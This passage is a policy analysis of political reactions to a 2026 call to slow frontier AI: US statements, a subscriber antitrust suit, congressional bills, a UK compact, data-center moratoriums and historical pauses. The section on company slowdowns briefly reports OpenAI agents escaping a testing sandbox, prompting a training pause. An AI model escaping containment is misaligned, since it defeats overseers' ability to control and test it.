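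The argument that the US would lose its lead to China is strong against a long pause by the US alone, but weaker against audits or incident reports, which need not slow development much. Johnson used it against emergency regulation as well as a moratorium, without explaining why safety rules would make the US lose that lead.

David Sacks, who co-chairs a White House advisory council on science and technology, had a different objection. He told the companies to slow down on their own if their unreleased models frightened them, and to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". This doesn't address their main difficulty, which is that any company slowing alone may lose customers and investors to its rivals. Sacks also questioned their motives. He suspected they wanted rules that would handicap newer rivals, and noted that they would face large legal claims if their products enabled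 a damaging cyberattack.

### Subscribers sue over the slowdown

On September 18, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They want to represent paid subscribers across the country. They argue that the companies made an illegal agreement when their leaders publicly backed Amodei's plan, and that slower progress would make subscriptions less valuable. According to Huamani's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), the plaintiffs trace the coordination to the July letter, whose signers described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow".

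The suit is poor evidence of a public backlash against slowing AI. Only four subscribers brought it, and they do not object to a company slowing its own work or to the companies asking Congress for rules. Their lead attorney, Nick Rowley, warned that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements controlled its safety.

The suit does show that a voluntary slowdown carries legal risks. Rivals who agree to slow down together may have to defend their agreement in court, while a company that slows down alone puts itself at a competitive disadvantage. Amodei's proposed waiver would help, but Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, said there was "no world" in which he would exempt such powerful companies from antitrust law, because they could use the exemption to stifle competition. Altman thought the companies could start on safety measures without a waiver. A pause required by law would largely avoid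 the problem, because the companies would be obeying the government, not making a private deal.

### From "hoax" to a task force

Within a week of Amodei's essay, Trump said he was forming an AI task force. On September 29 he gathered industry leaders at the White House to sign the Accord on Super Intelligence, his preferred term for AI. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia agreed to monitor their own models and have an internal team check those controls. An outside auditor would then assess whether the controls worked, and an independent committee of each company's board would oversee the process. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) notes that the agreement created no new regulatory requirements, though the signers accepted that writing the measures into law might eventually make sense.

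Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves. Vance welcomed it as an example of working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles' *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026). Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". Sacks was more satisfied and credited Trump's leadership with getting the companies to accept responsibility for safety, according to Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026).

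In October, Trump named the task force the Super Intelligence Force and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of it, the Washington Examiner reported. By early December it had told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month, according to Hashim and colleagues. The companies had voluntarily committed to an outside audit in September.

Trump's public statements remained mixed. Reuters quoted him in early November as saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the US far behind China. Bloomberg reported that on November 19 he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". He had become more willing to supervise AI companies since September, but he had not accepted a slowdown.

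### Did any company slow down?

OpenAI, which paused training after safety incidents, is the clearest case of a company stopping work. Its two-week pause in August came before Amodei's call. In late September its agents again escaped a sandbox, a sealed-off environment for testing software, and OpenAI was pausing training for a second time, according to a headline alongside Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). The second pause came two weeks after the call, but the immediate cause was the escape.

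There is little sign of a broader slowdown. On the day of the White House accord, OpenAI launched products designed to act more independently, including a personal assistant. Altman had delayed OpenAI's public share sale until at least 2027 because of safety concerns, but Basu reports that the company was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. Anthropic was still preparing its own share sale. In November, Amodei wrote that "everything is happening faster".

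Anthropic kept its promise to bring in embedded evaluators. They may make its development safer, and they could also help outsiders check whether a company has slowed down. This would be hard to know without such access because training continues under Amodei's plan. A company could slow down without visibly stopping anything, or say it had slowed down while moving as fast as before.

### Bills in Congress and a compact in Britain

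By December 4, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. The main differences, as Hashim and colleagues describe them, are these:

| Proposal | Leading sponsors | Who evaluates models | Main powers |
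|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Rep. Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Independent organizations | Can block dangerous models; no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Independent organizations | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Reps. Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats) and Celeste Maloy (Republican) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding safety standards, limits on growth in capabilities, liability for harm to third parties |

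The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what Amodei asked for. The act would let CAISI require companies to limit how quickly their models' capabilities grow, or to limit what they put into developing them, and to keep humans meaningfully involved. CAISI could in effect ban AI research carried out entirely by AI. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt development almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to come into force, which is too late if Amodei is right about what a swarm of agents could do within a year.

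Anthropic lobbied for weaker regulation than it supported publicly. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim's *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026) argues that the bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, and might even have made the release of a dangerous model harder to stop than it is under existing law. The following month, Amodei proposed principles for legislation that included testing and auditing, embedded evaluators and a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Lawmakers could reasonably ask whether Anthropic would support the draft bill or these principles in a negotiation.

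Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, responded sooner than most. On September 22, ten days after Amodei's essay, he said he would use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to broker a global AI agreement (Stanciuc, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, 2026). On November 30 he called on governments to agree that humans must always retain control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). His proposed agreement, the Manchester Compact, would cover human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks (EconoTimes, *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center*, 2026). It would not pause AI development, and other governments have yet to sign it.

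Burnham had his own reasons to act. He told a parliamentary committee that hackers who attacked the Department for Work and Pensions a week earlier had apparently had help from AI. The AI Security Institute, which Britain created after the 2023 letter, had also warned that current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that nobody could reliably show they would work on more powerful systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

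Most of these responses are preparation for catch-up. By early December, Congress had passed none of the three bills, and Britain had only a plan to negotiate. The task force's audit deadline comes closest to new oversight, but a president can drop it as easily as Trump dropped Biden's order. US interest showed no sign of fading that autumn, when lawmakers were drafting bills and the White House was asking for audits. After 2023, however, it had lasted well over a year before it faded.

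### Did the call help regulation or make slowing AI partisan?

The main evidence that Amodei's call opened room for regulation is how much stricter the bills became. In June, Trahan and Obernolte were willing to override state laws for three years, and the summer version of the FRONTIER Act focused on audits and reporting. By December, all three major proposals let the government block a model and left stronger state laws in place. Hashim called the change on state laws "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". The SAFE AI Act was also the first bill to directly address the pace of development, which few members of Congress had discussed before the summer.

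But the call was only one of several pressures on Congress. In a letter of September 16, Americans for Responsible Innovation, Consumer Reports, the Institute for Family Studies and other groups asked the Senate for binding safety standards (ARI, 2026). They cited that summer's incidents and whistleblowers' accounts, and mentioned the companies' recent promises of transparency mostly to argue that voluntary promises were not enough. An election was also approaching, and voters were souring on AI and data centers. Without the incidents, Amodei's essay would probably have had much less effect.

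Slowing AI also seems to have become a more partisan issue. Within days, several Democratic leaders and candidates were calling for sweeping regulation, while Republicans largely followed Trump. Obernolte, who led the original FRONTIER Act, was not formally a sponsor of the tougher version, although Trahan said they were still talking. Maloy was the only Republican behind any of the three proposals. The gap between Democrats and Republicans was also wider in September's polls.

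But the parties had started to divide before Amodei wrote anything. Former president Barack Obama had urged Democrats to campaign on AI the week before, and Trump had already rejected the fear of extinction. Not every Republican took Trump's position. Hawley objected to giving AI companies special treatment, and by December Nathaniel Moran, a Republican congressman, was arguing that his party should respond to voters' worries about AI with safeguards that still let the country move quickly.

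On balance, the call seems to have helped the case for testing and auditing AI but made a deliberate slowdown a more partisan issue. Trump, Johnson and many Democrats accepted some kind of guardrails, and the White House got the companies to agree to outside audits. But Trump and Johnson did not accept slower development, and only one Republican backed the one bill that would let the government limit the pace of development. Hashim and colleagues expect many more hearings once Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but Trump could still veto any bill it passes.

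## Moratoriums on data centers in the United States

By October 2026, nearly 500 American towns, cities and counties had paused or banned the building of data centers, according to Scripps News' *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026). These moratoriums are the closest thing to an AI pause that has lasted more than a few weeks. Companies train and run AI models in data centers, so a wide enough halt to construction would eventually limit their computing power.

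Officials usually stop data center construction for reasons other than the dangers of AI. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, imposed the first statewide moratorium in response to worries about energy demand, water, air quality and noise, according to ECOS's *New York Governor Issues First Statewide Moratorium on Large Scale Data Centers*. People who want lower electricity bills may not care whether anyone trains a more powerful model. The moratoriums also leave existing data centers running, so AI users lose nothing at first. They are good evidence of how voters and politicians react when a government stops part of the AI industry, but weaker evidence of how they would react to a pause justified by the dangers of AI.

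### The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill

One proposal does tie data centers to those dangers. Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, endorsed a national moratorium in December 2025 and was probably the first member of Congress to do so (Davidson, 2025, *Bernie Sanders endorses data center moratorium*). In March 2026 he introduced a bill, which he announced with Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democratic representative from New York. His office called it "a reasonable pause to the development of AI" (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*).

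The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill, would stop companies from building new AI data centers or upgrading existing ones, including projects already under way. It would cover any site that a company uses to develop or run AI models at scale, as well as any site that can draw more than 20 megawatts and has the dense power supply or liquid cooling that AI chips tend to need.

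The moratorium would have no end date. It would last until Congress passed laws that met a long list of conditions, and one of those laws would have to expressly end the moratorium. The laws would have to require government approval of AI products before release, prevent AI from displacing workers, and share the companies' wealth with the public. Data centers built afterwards could not raise electricity bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies. They would have to create union jobs, and affected communities could refuse them. Only the approval requirement deals with AI safety, and several of the other conditions would be hard to pass even as separate bills. The halt could therefore last for many years, unless a later Congress repealed it without meeting the conditions.

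The bill also tries to keep AI development from moving abroad by banning exports of chips, computers and networking equipment for large-scale AI to any country without comparable laws. Hardly any country has such laws, so the ban would probably apply to most American allies as well as to China. Sanders's office argued that this would stop a global race. The ban would hurt foreign developers who depend on American hardware, but they would keep the chips they already own and could buy others that the US government doesn't control.

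Some parts of the bill would help the government catch up. The Energy Department would publish quarterly reports on each AI data center's energy and water use, finances and wages, and could inspect sites and issue subpoenas to verify the information. Some of this would help a government that later wanted to limit training, because it would know where the large data centers were and how much power they used.

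Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version in June with nine cosponsors (Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, also called for a national moratorium, though Broadband Breakfast's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act* described the bill as unlikely to pass in the Republican-controlled Congress. His support may matter more from January 2027, when Democrats take over the House, because the bill went to his committee.

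### How many places have stopped construction

Local moratoriums spread quickly in 2026. Sanders's office counted more than 100 in March. Chang (2026), in *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans*, reported more than 300 bans and moratoriums from 2023 to the end of June, most of them enacted in 2026 and many in the Midwest and South. Little more than three months later, Scripps News reported nearly 500. These counts may differ in what they include, and the later two combine temporary moratoriums with permanent bans, but the growth is too large for those differences to explain.

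*Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reports that by August most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause data center construction. In California, local governments had passed or proposed at least 26 resolutions, moratoriums or bans since June, according to CalMatters' *California cities pull the plug on data centers* (2026).

States have been more cautious. Lawmakers in at least a dozen states proposed moratoriums, but only the legislatures of Maine and New York are known to have passed one, and neither bill had become law by early December. New York does have a statewide moratorium, because Governor Hochul ordered one.

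Maine's bill would have stopped the state from permitting data centers larger than 20 megawatts until November 2027. Governor Janet Mills, a Democrat, vetoed it in April because it had no exemption for a project in Jay, a town that has struggled since its mill closed (Associated Press, *Nation’s first state moratorium on data centers vetoed by Maine’s governor* (2026)). She wrote to legislators that she broadly supported the idea of a moratorium (Mak and Hewitt Jones, *Maine Gov. Mills vetoes data center moratorium bill* (2026)). Nearly all Democratic legislators had voted for the bill, but its supporters fell well short of the two-thirds they needed to override the veto (Bloomberg Government, *Maine Governor Mills Vetoes Statewide Data Center Moratorium* (2026)). The hope of new jobs in one town was enough to defeat a bill that most of the legislature wanted. An AI pause would threaten jobs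 in many more places, and each would have a governor or a member of Congress to represent its interests.

The local moratoriums have barely slowed the industry. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* puts the delayed capacity at 2.3 gigawatts, compared with 38 gigawatts expected to come online in 2027. This is partly because many local governments act before a developer has proposed anything, according to Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026). Residents of those places have not lost jobs or tax revenue they were counting on, so their lack of anger is weak evidence of how people would react to a moratorium that stopped projects already under construction.

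### What officials did with the time

New York's legislature passed a one-year moratorium on certain permits for large data centers on June 4, 2026, by 44 votes to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium* (2026). The bill also placed new obligations on developers. Governor Hochul did not sign it and instead put her own one-year pause on large data centers (Hughes, *Hochul puts one-year pause on large data centers in New York State*, 2026).

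Hochul's order of July 14 paused state environmental permits for data centers that can use 50 megawatts or more. The pause will last until the Department of Public Service completes a study of the industry's effects on the grid, water, air and nearby communities. She expects the study to take about a year, but the order contains no deadline, as Foley's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) points out.

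New York's order has broad exceptions. Developers whose applications were already complete can go ahead, local permits are unaffected, and data centers used mainly for manufacturing, medicine, education or research are exempt. During the pause, officials are supposed to write environmental standards, protections for electricity customers and a plan for investment in host communities, according to MeriTalk SLG's *New York Pauses New Hyperscale Data Centers for Up to One Year*. If they finish, the state will have caught up on regulating data centers' electricity and water use, but it will not have learned whether the AI models running in them are safe.

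Some New York lawmakers think the order is too weak. On December 2, a bill with stringent rules for data centers was still on its way to the governor, and many upstate residents and environmental advocates wanted her to sign it (Dalban 2026, *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far*). They have stayed engaged through the first five months of the moratorium, though that is a short time to judge by.

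Nashville paused new data centers for a year and passed stricter zoning rules in July 2026, about seven months into the pause. The moratorium was due to expire on December 1, after which developers could apply under the new rules. Focal News' *Nashville's Data Center Moratorium Ends Dec. 1* (2026) expected the expiry to revive the argument over energy use and the effect on neighborhoods. This is close to what supporters of a fixed-term AI pause hope for, since the city wrote its rules before the deadline and then let the moratorium lapse. But zoning is familiar work for a city, and Nashville didn't have to solve a research problem before writing its rules.

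Other places have needed longer:

- Edmond, Oklahoma, voted 5–0 in November to extend its moratorium to the end of June 2027, to give officials more time to study possible rules. Greenwood (2026), in *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*, reports the vote.
- Baltimore County, Maryland, added a year to its moratorium in September, according to Bansil (2026), in *5 things to know about data centers in Baltimore County*.
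- Cherokee County, Georgia, more than doubled the length of its moratorium in August. It still had no ordinance dedicated to data centers, as WSB-TV's *Data center moratorium more than doubled after metro Atlanta commission vote* (2026) notes.

These extensions fit Matthew Barnett's prediction that officials will keep prolonging a pause until they have met some condition. They don't show how often officials prolong moratoriums, because reporters are more likely to cover a vote to extend a moratorium than the expiry of one.

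Arguments about who should write the rules can also take up time during a moratorium. Palm Beach County, Florida, abandoned a task force of residents during its one-year moratorium and decided to hire consultants instead (Hoffman (2026), in *Palm Beach County scraps resident task force for AI data centers*). Hill County, Texas, rescinded its one-year moratorium after a developer sued, but at the same time it adopted review requirements that make large projects disclose more about their plans (Rivas Valenzuela (2026), in *Hill County drops data center moratorium after lawsuit, adopts new review requirements*).

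### Polls and the November 2026 elections

Most Americans dislike data centers, at least near their homes. *The Midterms’ Biggest Loser is a Political Lesson* (Slade, Stockton and colleagues, 2026) cites a March 2026 Gallup poll in which 70% disapproved of data centers. Gallup seems to have asked about data centers in people's own area, not whether the country should build them. People who oppose one nearby may still accept them elsewhere, as many do with power stations and prisons.

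Voters also favored restrictions when they decided directly. Greenwood cites a count by Ballotpedia, an election reference site, of at least 50 local ballot measures on data centers in 2026. Voters had decided 47 of them by November 4 and chose tighter controls in 46. Slade and colleagues, who write for an outlet that favors restrictions, calculate that 77% of the roughly 266,000 votes on local measures were for restricting data centers. The margin is large, but only a few thousand people voted per measure, and most of the measures were probably in places where opposition was already strong enough to get one onto the ballot.

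The midterm elections on November 3 were a larger test. Campaigns spent more than $380 million on television ads that mentioned data centers, and Democrats outspent Republicans on the subject by more than three to one, according to ABC News' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026). Democrats won control of Congress and took governorships from Republicans in Texas, Ohio, Georgia, Nevada and Iowa. Gina Hinojosa, who won in Texas, had called on the sitting governor to impose a moratorium until the legislature could meet and pass restrictions (Ruddock, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, 2026).

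*Support for Data Center Regulation Gains Ground in 2026 Midterm Elections* (2026) uses preliminary results and classifies the winners by their public positions. It was published by Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security consultancy 10a Labs.

| Winning candidates | Back a ban or moratorium | Back regulation or conditional development |
|---|---|---|
| Congress (393) | 16% | 62% |
| Governors (34) | 35% | 59% |

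Supporting a moratorium clearly didn't prevent candidates from winning, but it is much harder to say whether it helped them. Data Center Watch's results cover only winners, so they can't show whether supporters of a moratorium won more often than opponents. Democrats were more likely to support a moratorium and had a very good year, so many of these candidates might have won anyway. ABC News also reports that data centers were not among the top issues for most voters.

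The candidates' behavior is better evidence. David Crowley, a Democrat running for governor of Wisconsin, at first opposed any moratorium. His Republican opponent attacked him for being too soft on data centers, and Crowley changed his mind and won. Both campaigns evidently thought that opposing a moratorium would lose votes. Clayton Tucker, the first Democrat elected Texas agriculture commissioner since 1986, said his promise to fight data centers had been critical because ranchers everywhere were worried about water. But winners often credit their favorite issue, and the effect of Tucker's promise is hard to separate from the wider Democratic success in Texas.

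After the election, OpenAI published new commitments to the communities where it builds and asked policymakers for "clear rules for how the industry builds". The Data Center Coalition, an industry association, warned that places with a moratorium could miss out on tax revenue and payments from technology companies. If those losses become visible, some of the public anger at data centers could shift to the moratoriums. There was little sign of this by December. Tech analysts quoted in CBS News' *Midterm elections could zap the data center buildout, experts say* (2026) said the new governors were likely to slow construction, which would make the next year a more serious test of whether that shift happens.

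### Anton Leicht's argument against a pause

About a week after Sanders introduced his bill, Anton Leicht, who works on international AI policy, argued in *Press Play To Continue* that even people who care only about preventing an AI catastrophe should oppose a pause. He thinks AI development is going better than anyone had a right to expect, because a shortage of computing power limits its speed, several private companies compete at the frontier, and democracies control most of the supply chain. He argued that the industry that emerged after a pause might be harder to govern.

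Leicht argues that ideas that begin at both political extremes rarely pass, because moderates don't want to be seen as radicals. Sanders, who supports a pause, is on the left of American politics, and the Republican senator Josh Hawley, who expressed sympathy with his concerns, is a populist on the right. For a moderate who wants some AI regulation, condemning the moratorium is an easy way to show that he or she isn't against technology. Two Democratic senators, Mark Warner and John Fetterman, condemned it within hours, using terms such as "idiocy" and "China First".

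In the states, moderates mostly did the opposite. Hochul, a mainstream Democrat, imposed a moratorium. Mills, also a mainstream Democrat, vetoed a moratorium bill but endorsed the idea. Crowley moved toward a moratorium under pressure from his opponent. New Hampshire's Republican governor, Kelly Ayotte, proposed a temporary pause on data center construction in her state's 2027 budget. Leicht underestimated how popular the idea would become once it was about electricity and water.

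But Leicht's prediction was about a national pause, and it has been more accurate nationally. Only about one in six winning congressional candidates supported a ban or moratorium at any level of government, and none of the three major AI bills of December 2026 would stop data center construction. Members of Congress can call for strict rules on data centers and still reject a national halt, as Leicht expected moderates to do.

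If a pause did pass, Leicht expects safety advocates to lose when the details were settled, because most of the coalition cares more about jobs, electricity or the power of big companies than about catastrophe, and has bigger lobbies. Politicians would also want a victory before the presidential primaries, so they would pass a national moratorium and leave the international treaty for later. Money, chips and researchers would then move to countries that had not paused. Leicht thinks the bill's export controls wouldn't prevent this, because supply chains can relocate and other countries could pool the chips they already have.

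No national moratorium has passed, so nobody has seen whether one would push AI development abroad. The halts that did pass support Leicht's claim about priorities. New York's study covers the grid, water, air and communities, and the exemptions depend on what a data center is for, not on how dangerous its models might be. Even Sanders's bill, whose sponsors talk about the future of humanity, gives much more space to jobs, household bills and the environment than to testing AI. A moratorium written for these reasons can still slow AI if it covers enough places, and its local supporters have no reason to wait for a treaty.

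The third part of the argument concerns the radical flank effect, in which a movement's extreme wing helps its moderates win by making them look reasonable. Leicht argues that this effect requires moderates who share the radicals' aims but prefer gentler methods. But Warner and Fetterman rejected the radicals' whole premise. If moderates did borrow from the radicals, they would take up the popular complaints about jobs but not the fear of catastrophe.

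This looked more convincing in the spring than by December. Many politicians now want conditions on data center construction without a halt, so there is a large moderate wing, and OpenAI is asking for rules too. On AI safety, Democrat Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act proposes part of Sanders's radical bill without the halt, because its approval process resembles one of Sanders's conditions for ending his moratorium.

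This overlap doesn't prove that Sanders helped. Schiff's bill followed a summer of AI incidents and Amodei's call for a slowdown, either of which could have prompted it without a moratorium bill. The data center case is more persuasive, because the threat of a ban gives developers an obvious reason to accept conditions. It also fits Leicht's warning about what moderates would borrow, since most of those conditions concern electricity, water and money.

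Pause advocates have replies to this, some of which Leicht sets out. One is that today's bills prepare for the day after a serious accident, when politics could change quickly. The Hugging Face incident was a small test of this, and it led Congress toward audits and approval of models, not a pause. A disaster that killed people might affect Congress differently. Advocates also say proposing a pause widens the range of policies that politicians will discuss. Leicht accepts that this can justify building a coalition, but not choosing a policy that would do harm if it passed.

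The most committed advocates argue that if AI is heading for disaster, any movement is better than none. Leicht would start with transparency and whistleblower protections, then build up independent auditing, and regulate further once auditors have found what is wrong. Whether there is time for that depends on how soon AI becomes dangerous.

The advocates' argument also assumes that a failed campaign for a pause does no lasting damage, but such a campaign could make slowing AI a cause for one party. Half of the Democrats who won governorships in November supported a ban or moratorium, compared with 8% of the Republicans. In Congress, the figures were 23% and 3%. The parties disagree much less about regulating construction than about halting it. Republicans also campaigned against data centers, including Crowley's opponent, and Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, has called for limits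 on them, according to *Maine Governor Mills Vetoes Statewide Data Center Moratorium* (Ryan, 2026).

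## How people reacted to halts they felt directly: offshore drilling, a Covid vaccine, TikTok and ChatGPT

Most data center moratoriums have stopped buildings that nobody yet worked in or used. Governments have also halted industries and products that people already depended on, including offshore drilling, a Covid vaccine, TikTok and ChatGPT. These four halts lasted from 14 hours to about four and a half months, and pollsters or economists measured at least part of the reaction to each.

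### Offshore drilling, 2010

On April 20, 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers and began the largest offshore oil spill in US history. At the end of May, with oil still pouring into the Gulf of Mexico, the Obama administration imposed a six-month moratorium on drilling new wells in deep water, which stopped work at 33 exploratory wells. Wells already producing could continue, so drivers noticed no difference when they bought gas. The losses fell on rig crews, supply-boat companies, and the towns where both were based.

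The boat companies sued, and on June 22 Martin Feldman, a federal judge in New Orleans, blocked the moratorium because the government had not explained why one rig's failure justified stopping all the others. Engineers who had advised the government also complained that its safety report wrongly implied they had endorsed the halt. Interior Secretary Ken Salazar issued a revised moratorium on July 12 and lifted it on October 12, seven weeks early. But officials did not approve another well of the kind they had stopped until the end of February 2011, so a de facto moratorium continued for more than four months.

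The moratorium caused a backlash in Louisiana. About 11,000 people filled an arena in Lafayette in July to protest against it. Mary Landrieu, a Democratic senator from the state, held up the confirmation of President Obama's nominee for budget director for almost two months to get drilling restarted. She obstructed a president of her own party because so many of her voters worked in oil or knew someone who did.

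In Pew's national polls, support for more offshore drilling fell from 63% in February 2010 to 44% in June. Yet Bloomberg found in July that 73% of Americans thought a ban on deepwater drilling was unnecessary. Many people evidently became warier of drilling but still considered a ban excessive. By March 2011, support for more drilling had risen back to 57%. A government that pauses AI after an accident might likewise have less than a year before the public's alarm fades.

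Critics of the moratorium predicted severe economic damage. Louisiana's governor, Bobby Jindal, warned that his state could lose more than 20,000 jobs. *The Economic Cost of a Moratorium* (2010), from the Institute for Energy Research, a group that favors free markets in energy, forecast billions of dollars in lost activity around the Gulf. That September, federal economists put the loss at up to 8,000 to 12,000 jobs and expected most of them to return once drilling resumed. They also pointed out that drilling would probably have slowed even without a moratorium, because the spill had raised safety concerns about the whole industry.

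The economist Joseph Aldy, who had advised the Obama White House on energy, later found that employment and wages in Louisiana's coastal parishes rose after the spill, especially in the parishes that relied most on oil. Florida's Gulf Coast, which had a lot of tourism but no drilling, lost jobs.

Aldy estimated the combined effect of the spill, the cleanup and the moratorium, so the moratorium may still have done harm. BP, which owned most of the well, was spending heavily on cleanup crews and compensation for people along the coast, which probably hid some of the losses from the drilling halt. Many rig owners also kept their crews and used the time for maintenance because they expected to be drilling again within months. They would have had less reason to do so if the halt had no end date. Aldy's result is good evidence that forecasts made during a political fight can be far too high, but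 an AI pause would not come with a cleanup that hired thousands of people.

The government used the time well. Before the spill, the Minerals Management Service both collected money from oil companies and policed their safety. Salazar broke it up, and by October 2011 separate bodies handled leasing, safety and revenue. New rules on well design and on the equipment that seals a well in an emergency came into force in October 2010. Congress passed no major drilling safety law. Officials made these overdue changes under legal powers they already had, whereas most AI regulators lack the powers they would need.

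### The Johnson & Johnson vaccine, 2021

On April 13, 2021, US health agencies paused use of Johnson & Johnson's Covid vaccine after six recipients developed a rare type of blood clot. They reviewed the cases and lifted the pause ten days later. Critics feared the pause would scare people away from all Covid vaccines at the height of the vaccination campaign. It has been studied more closely than most halts because several teams were already surveying Americans about vaccines when it began.

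Trust in Johnson & Johnson's Covid vaccine fell sharply after the pause. SurveyMonkey's *Poll*, which draws on a survey of more than 40,000 people a week, found that 47% of unvaccinated adults who wanted a Covid vaccine were willing to take Johnson & Johnson's on the day before the pause was announced. About a week later, 19% were. The fall was similar for men and women and across age groups, although most of the danger was to younger women. Jacobson (2021) notes in *Did U.S. pause on Johnson & Johnson vaccine help or harm vaccine confidence?* that the share of Americans who thought the vaccine safe fell from 52% to 37% in YouGov's polling. The vaccine did not recover after the pause ended. Regulators sharply restricted it in May 2022, and it later disappeared from the American market.

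There is much more disagreement about the other vaccines. Researchers from four universities surveyed more than 18,750 people between April 1 and 26, and found that the share most eager to be vaccinated was 70% before the pause, 69% during it and 70% afterwards. They also re-interviewed 1,143 unvaccinated people who had answered before the pause and found them slightly more favorable to vaccination, according to Northwestern University's *Attitudes toward vaccination more favorable after J&J vaccine pause* (2021). Because the same people answered both times, the change can't be due to differences between two groups. But the second interviews took place from April 17 to 19, during the pause, so they show only the first reaction.

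Hsieh, Rak and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of the suspension of the J&J COVID-19 vaccine on vaccine hesitancy*, found a similar result using Census Bureau surveys from January to late April. The trend in the share of adults hesitant about vaccination did not change significantly, but people who were already hesitant became more worried about whether the vaccines were safe and effective.

Salmon, Schuh and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of vaccine pause due to Thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome*, looked only at unvaccinated people, 56,193 of whom answered between March 30 and May 13. The share who were hesitant or opposed rose by 0.7 percentage points a day before the pause and by 0.4 points a day during it, then stopped rising afterwards. The levelling off may owe little to the pause or to its end, because eager people were getting vaccinated throughout the survey and leaving the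 group. That alone would make the remaining people look more hesitant each day, and the rise would tail off as the eager ones ran out.

Some of the same people reported a bigger effect when the researchers asked about it directly. After reading about the pause, 48% of unvaccinated respondents said it made them less willing to take the Johnson & Johnson vaccine, and 43% said the same of the Pfizer or Moderna vaccines, which use a different technology. In another survey, of 557 people, 48% said the pause had reduced their confidence in vaccine safety, according to the Alliance for Pandemic Preparedness, a group at the University of Washington. Many greatly overestimated the danger. After reading that there had been "a small number of reports" of clots, 58% guessed at least 100 cases.

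The largest estimate of harm comes from a Stanford undergraduate thesis, *Modeling Vaccination as a Diffusion Process* (Kohler, 2022). Kohler used a model of how new technologies spread to project how many people would have been vaccinated without the pause. Compared with that projection, the shortfall was about 1.2 million first doses a week, or 11 million people by mid-June, and it affected every brand.

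These results differ partly because the researchers measured different things. SurveyMonkey and YouGov asked about one brand of vaccine, which people could reject and still choose another. Surveys that compared answers before and after the pause found little change in overall willingness to be vaccinated, while surveys that asked people how the pause had affected them found a lot. Someone who never intended to get vaccinated can easily say the pause made them less willing, because it gives them a respectable reason. The before-and-after comparisons are therefore more trustworthy, though they cover only a few weeks.

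Kohler had the advantage of counting doses instead of intentions, since people often don't do what they tell pollsters they will. But the estimate depends on the model being right about a spring when vaccination was due to slow anyway, because fewer eager people were left to vaccinate. The university researchers expected rates to keep falling for that reason. Eleven million is probably much too high, although the surveys can't rule out a smaller loss among people who were wavering.

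Most people did not blame the regulators. Jacobson cites an Axios/Ipsos poll in which 91% of respondents had heard of the pause, and 88% of those called it a responsible decision. But the effect on trust depended heavily on what people had thought of the authorities beforehand. Salmon and colleagues asked whether the pause had changed respondents' trust in the system that monitors vaccine safety:

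| Trust in the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) | Pause increased trust in the safety system | Pause reduced trust in the safety system |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the CDC | 46.6% | 13.3% |
| Did not trust the CDC | 19.1% | 51.6% |

The announcement reassured one group and confirmed the other's suspicions. That is a bad sign for an AI pause ordered by the US government, because most Americans disapprove of how the president handles AI. If officials pause AI over a danger the public cannot see, they may persuade mainly people who already trusted them.

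The vaccine pause also had advantages that an AI pause would lack. Two other vaccines were available the same day, and officials could count the blood clots and ended the pause in ten days.

### TikTok, 2023 to 2026

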